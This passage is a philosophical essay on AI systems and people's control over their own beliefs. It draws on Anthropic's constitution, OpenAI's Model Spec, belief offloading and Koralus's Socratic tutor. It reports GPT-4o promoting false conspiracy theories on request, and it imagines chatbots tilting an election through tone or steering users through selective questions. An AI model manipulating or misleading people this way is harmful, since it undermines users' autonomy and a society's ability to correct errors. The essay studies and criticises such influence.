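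This test catches the friend's dinner invitation and the health department's secret payments to hairdressers. It would miss the doctor who tells his patient a diagnosis she asked not to hear, because he hides nothing. Other parts of the constitution deal better with open intrusions. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning.

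That right is a form of sovereignty. But the constitution also uses a standard closer to non-alienation, treating dependence on AI as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic hopes Claude will help people be "smarter and saner by their own lights". It also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, which is closer to the intellectual virtue Matheson describes.

Promoting independence can conflict with respecting sovereignty. If Luna asks for the chemical formula of caffeine, she has decided to defer, and a chatbot that made her work it out would promote her independence but undermine her sovereignty. The reflection standard handles this case correctly, since she would hardly regret not having derived the formula. It is less helpful for a student who always wants the answer now and may wish in ten years that he had learned to think.

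Anthropic gives some of these aims more force than others. Askell and colleagues describe honesty, which for them includes not manipulating people, as close to an absolute rule. Claude has to weigh independent thinking against whatever else the user needs. On this view, people's claim to control how they form their beliefs is nearly a constraint against manipulating them, and a weaker reason to help them think for themselves.

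OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) starts from a narrower worry, that a model might steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It says the model must never do this, and it counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. It also prohibits using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI published a new version in October 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these basic prohibitions are unchanged.

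The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI considers a user who might later regret sending an angry email, or who might decide on reflection that a harder choice better fits her deeper commitments. The model may point this out and help her reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

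This is very nearly Enoch's distinction between non-alienation and sovereignty. The model may serve the user's non-alienation by reminding her of what she cares about, but she is sovereign and decides what happens next. It could remind the father in Enoch's example about his diet but not take away his dessert. Mowshowitz summarises the position as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it.

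He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Kofi would present a difficult case if he asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in a leaflet about explosives in the towers. He hasn't asked whether the theory is true, so a long rebuttal would be an intrusion. But if the chatbot says nothing, it helps him spread the error. It seems to respect both his sovereignty and his interest in the truth if it mentions once that the claim about steel is wrong and then corrects the spelling.

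Writing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. In the 2026 conspiracy experiment, for example, GPT-4o promoted false theories on request with its ordinary safeguards in place.

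The developer may also have its own interests. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* points to a potential conflict between the loyalty Anthropic expects from Claude and Claude's commitment to an environment in which people can trust what they learn. If a user asks Claude whether Anthropic's products are safe, her opinion of the company will depend partly on a system the company trained. A citizen faces the same difficulty when officials choose which criticisms of them she may hear.

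### Belief offloading

The rules against manipulation concern what the AI does. People can also give up control over their beliefs without anyone trying to take it, simply by relying on a chatbot too much. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading. They compare it to saving passwords on a computer instead of memorising them, except that what a person hands over is the forming, keeping or revising of a belief. They give three conditions:

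1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of how the AI presented, combined or recommended something.
2. She then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief lasts and goes on guiding her thoughts and actions in other situations.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, a rather posh supermarket, and she goes there. Over time she and other people come to associate her with a posh crowd she never meant to join. Months later a friend points out that most of their group go to ALDI, which is cheaper and would have suited her better. In a contrasting case, the chatbot does the research and tells a user that Waitrose is closer and ALDI is cheaper, but leaves the choice to the user, who picks ALDI.

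The example shows how the effects of a small piece of advice can spread to other beliefs, including a person's beliefs about herself. But the newcomer's problem seems to be mainly alienation. She asked for the recommendation and was free to ignore it, yet she ended up with habits that didn't fit her commitments. Advice from a badly informed cousin could have had the same effect.

The three conditions are also too broad. Kofi's new belief about the towers meets all of them if he keeps it and acts on it, for instance by throwing away his leaflets, even though he had evidence, understood it and could have rejected it. Guingrich and colleagues say that AI differs from ordinary testimony because it generates or frames a claim instead of passing on a belief held elsewhere. But a doctor who combines a dozen studies into advice does much the same. They also leave unclear whether all three conditions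 are necessary. Their formal definition requires all three, but they later say that the first two may be enough.

Their distinction between delegating and offloading is more useful. Someone delegates if she asks a chatbot to collect the arguments for and against a policy and then makes up her own mind. She offloads if she accepts a claim mainly because the AI endorsed it, or keeps believing it only as long as the AI endorses it. Offloading isn't always a loss. Luna accepts the formula for caffeine mainly on Cora's word, and she is right to, because she knows she is deferring and has good reason to think Cora is reliable.

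The worrying cases are therefore the ones Guingrich and colleagues call unintentional, where rankings, defaults or wording shape a belief without the person noticing, much as placing a salad at eye level can lead a diner to choose it. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Koralus's Socratic machine

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks people will need AI to cope with the growing number of decisions they face. They may be overwhelmed without it, but if they use it, whoever controls the system may end up framing their choices for them, which he calls "autocomplete for life". He grants that some defaults are unavoidable but denies that this makes deliberate nudging unavoidable, just as the existence of cities doesn't show that somebody must have planned them.

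He imagines ordering dinner from a delivery app in a hurry. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, even after an hour's thought. But the app displays a large sign showing what is most popular today, and he orders that because he is afraid of missing out. The sign is accurate and removes no options, but it prompts him to decide for a reason he would reject if he thought about it.

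Koralus generalises this into an account of when a judgement is a person's own. He thinks people aim for judgements that they would still hold, by their own standards, whichever relevant questions they considered. He calls this erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for questioning. Nobody has to consider every question. A diner, for example, needn't wonder whether nicer friends are eating at another table. If someone else's question helps a person reach a stable judgement, that judgement is still her own.

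He therefore wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure a student knows the main positions and has faced the hardest questions about his own, but doesn't try to convert him. The tutor hasn't failed if the student finishes the course disagreeing with him.

Koralus cites the 2024 conspiracy experiment as an early sign that AI can change people's views in a way that preserves their autonomy. But the model in that experiment was instructed to lower people's belief, and his tutor would not be. The model also failed when it couldn't use facts, which suggests that questions alone wouldn't have helped Kofi much. Koralus can accept this because he counts an observation that challenges someone's assumptions as a way of raising a question, so his tutor could tell Kofi how steel behaves in a fire. If Kofi understood the answer and still believed in the explosives, the tutor's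 task would be complete, while the persuader would look for something else that might work on him.

Questions can also steer people. If a chatbot asked Ines only about loneliness, dark winters and the price of flats, it could talk her out of moving to Norway without making any claims. Koralus accepts that questions can be manipulative and that a tutor's own opinions influence which ones he asks. He therefore requires the system itself to seek the truth. He also wants users to own and control their systems, keep their conversations private, and choose among sets of questions developed by different communities.

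These requirements conflict in a case like Kofi's. If he can choose whose questions the system asks, he may choose those of a forum where everyone already believes in the explosives. If the system overrides his choice for the sake of truth, somebody else has decided which questions he should face. Koralus's idea of a stable judgement is a version of non-alienation, and his demand for user control protects sovereignty, so Koralus faces the same choice between them as Enoch's son does with the dessert. A system that showed Kofi which questions his forum leaves out, and let him decide whether to consider them, would come close to meeting both requirements.

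### Does scale make a moral difference?

If a chatbot may give Kofi evidence, it is hard to see how it could wrong him by giving the same evidence to a million other people. A company that kept its chatbot away from the subject would also leave some people with an error it could have helped them correct. If a million believers had conversations like those in the 2024 experiment, and a quarter of them came to doubt their theory, that would be 250,000 people. The real number would probably be smaller, since many believers would never start the conversation.

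Askell and colleagues nevertheless argue that Claude should be restrained about nudging people towards its own views, because it talks to so many people that this could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Suppose ten million people vote in an election between two candidates, and a chatbot's slightly warmer tone about one of them leads one voter in 100 to switch to that candidate. Those 100,000 switches change the gap between the candidates by 200,000 votes, or two percentage points, because each takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. No voter would notice anything odd in her own conversation, and each might have only a trivial complaint, but whoever set the tone could have decided the election.

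Personalisation makes this power harder to detect. Koralus points out that when everyone sees the same warning label on a sugary drink, they can argue about whether it should be there. If an AI influences each person differently, people have no shared experience to argue about, even though the AI might be moving a million of them in the same direction.

Scale also changes what happens when the adviser is wrong. Suppose a million people each ask a different human adviser, and each adviser independently gets one question in ten wrong. On any given question, about 100,000 people will be misled, but the other 900,000 could correct them. Now suppose they all ask one AI system that gets only one question in 50 wrong and gives everyone the same answer. On average it misleads 20,000 people per question, a fifth as many. But when it is wrong, it misleads all million people at once, so none of them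 can point out the mistake to the others.

Guingrich and colleagues worry that relying on a few similar models will make people's beliefs, and the ways they justify them, more alike. This is the same problem as experts copying one another, but across a whole population. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, add that human review of what AI systems produce may become obsolete. Koralus thinks a society's ability to correct itself matters more in the long run than how accurate its beliefs are today.

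Agreement isn't a fault in itself, though. Nearly everyone believes that the Earth goes round the Sun, and nobody would be freer if a third of them doubted it. It matters more whether people could find out that the system was wrong. If it showed a million people the evidence about steel, with sources they could check, instead of only telling them that the theory is false, some engineers among them would notice a mistake, and people wouldn't have to wait for the company to find it.

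Giving people evidence isn't wrong just because an AI system reaches many of them, but the developer's obligations grow with the number of people the system reaches. A friend who exaggerates a little does limited harm, but a company whose chatbot exaggerates in the same direction to everyone should have to let outsiders test what it says and disclose any instructions to favour a conclusion.

A chatbot should also be more careful than a friend about raising subjects nobody asked about. Rui knows Ines and can tell when she has had enough. A chatbot that brought up vaccines whenever people asked for a recipe would intrude on millions of strangers it knew much less about. If a user asks whether vaccines are safe, the chatbot should tell her plainly that they are and show her why. If she asks for a soup recipe and mentions that she has stopped taking her insulin because of something she read,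 it should tell her that stopping could kill her, even though she didn't ask.
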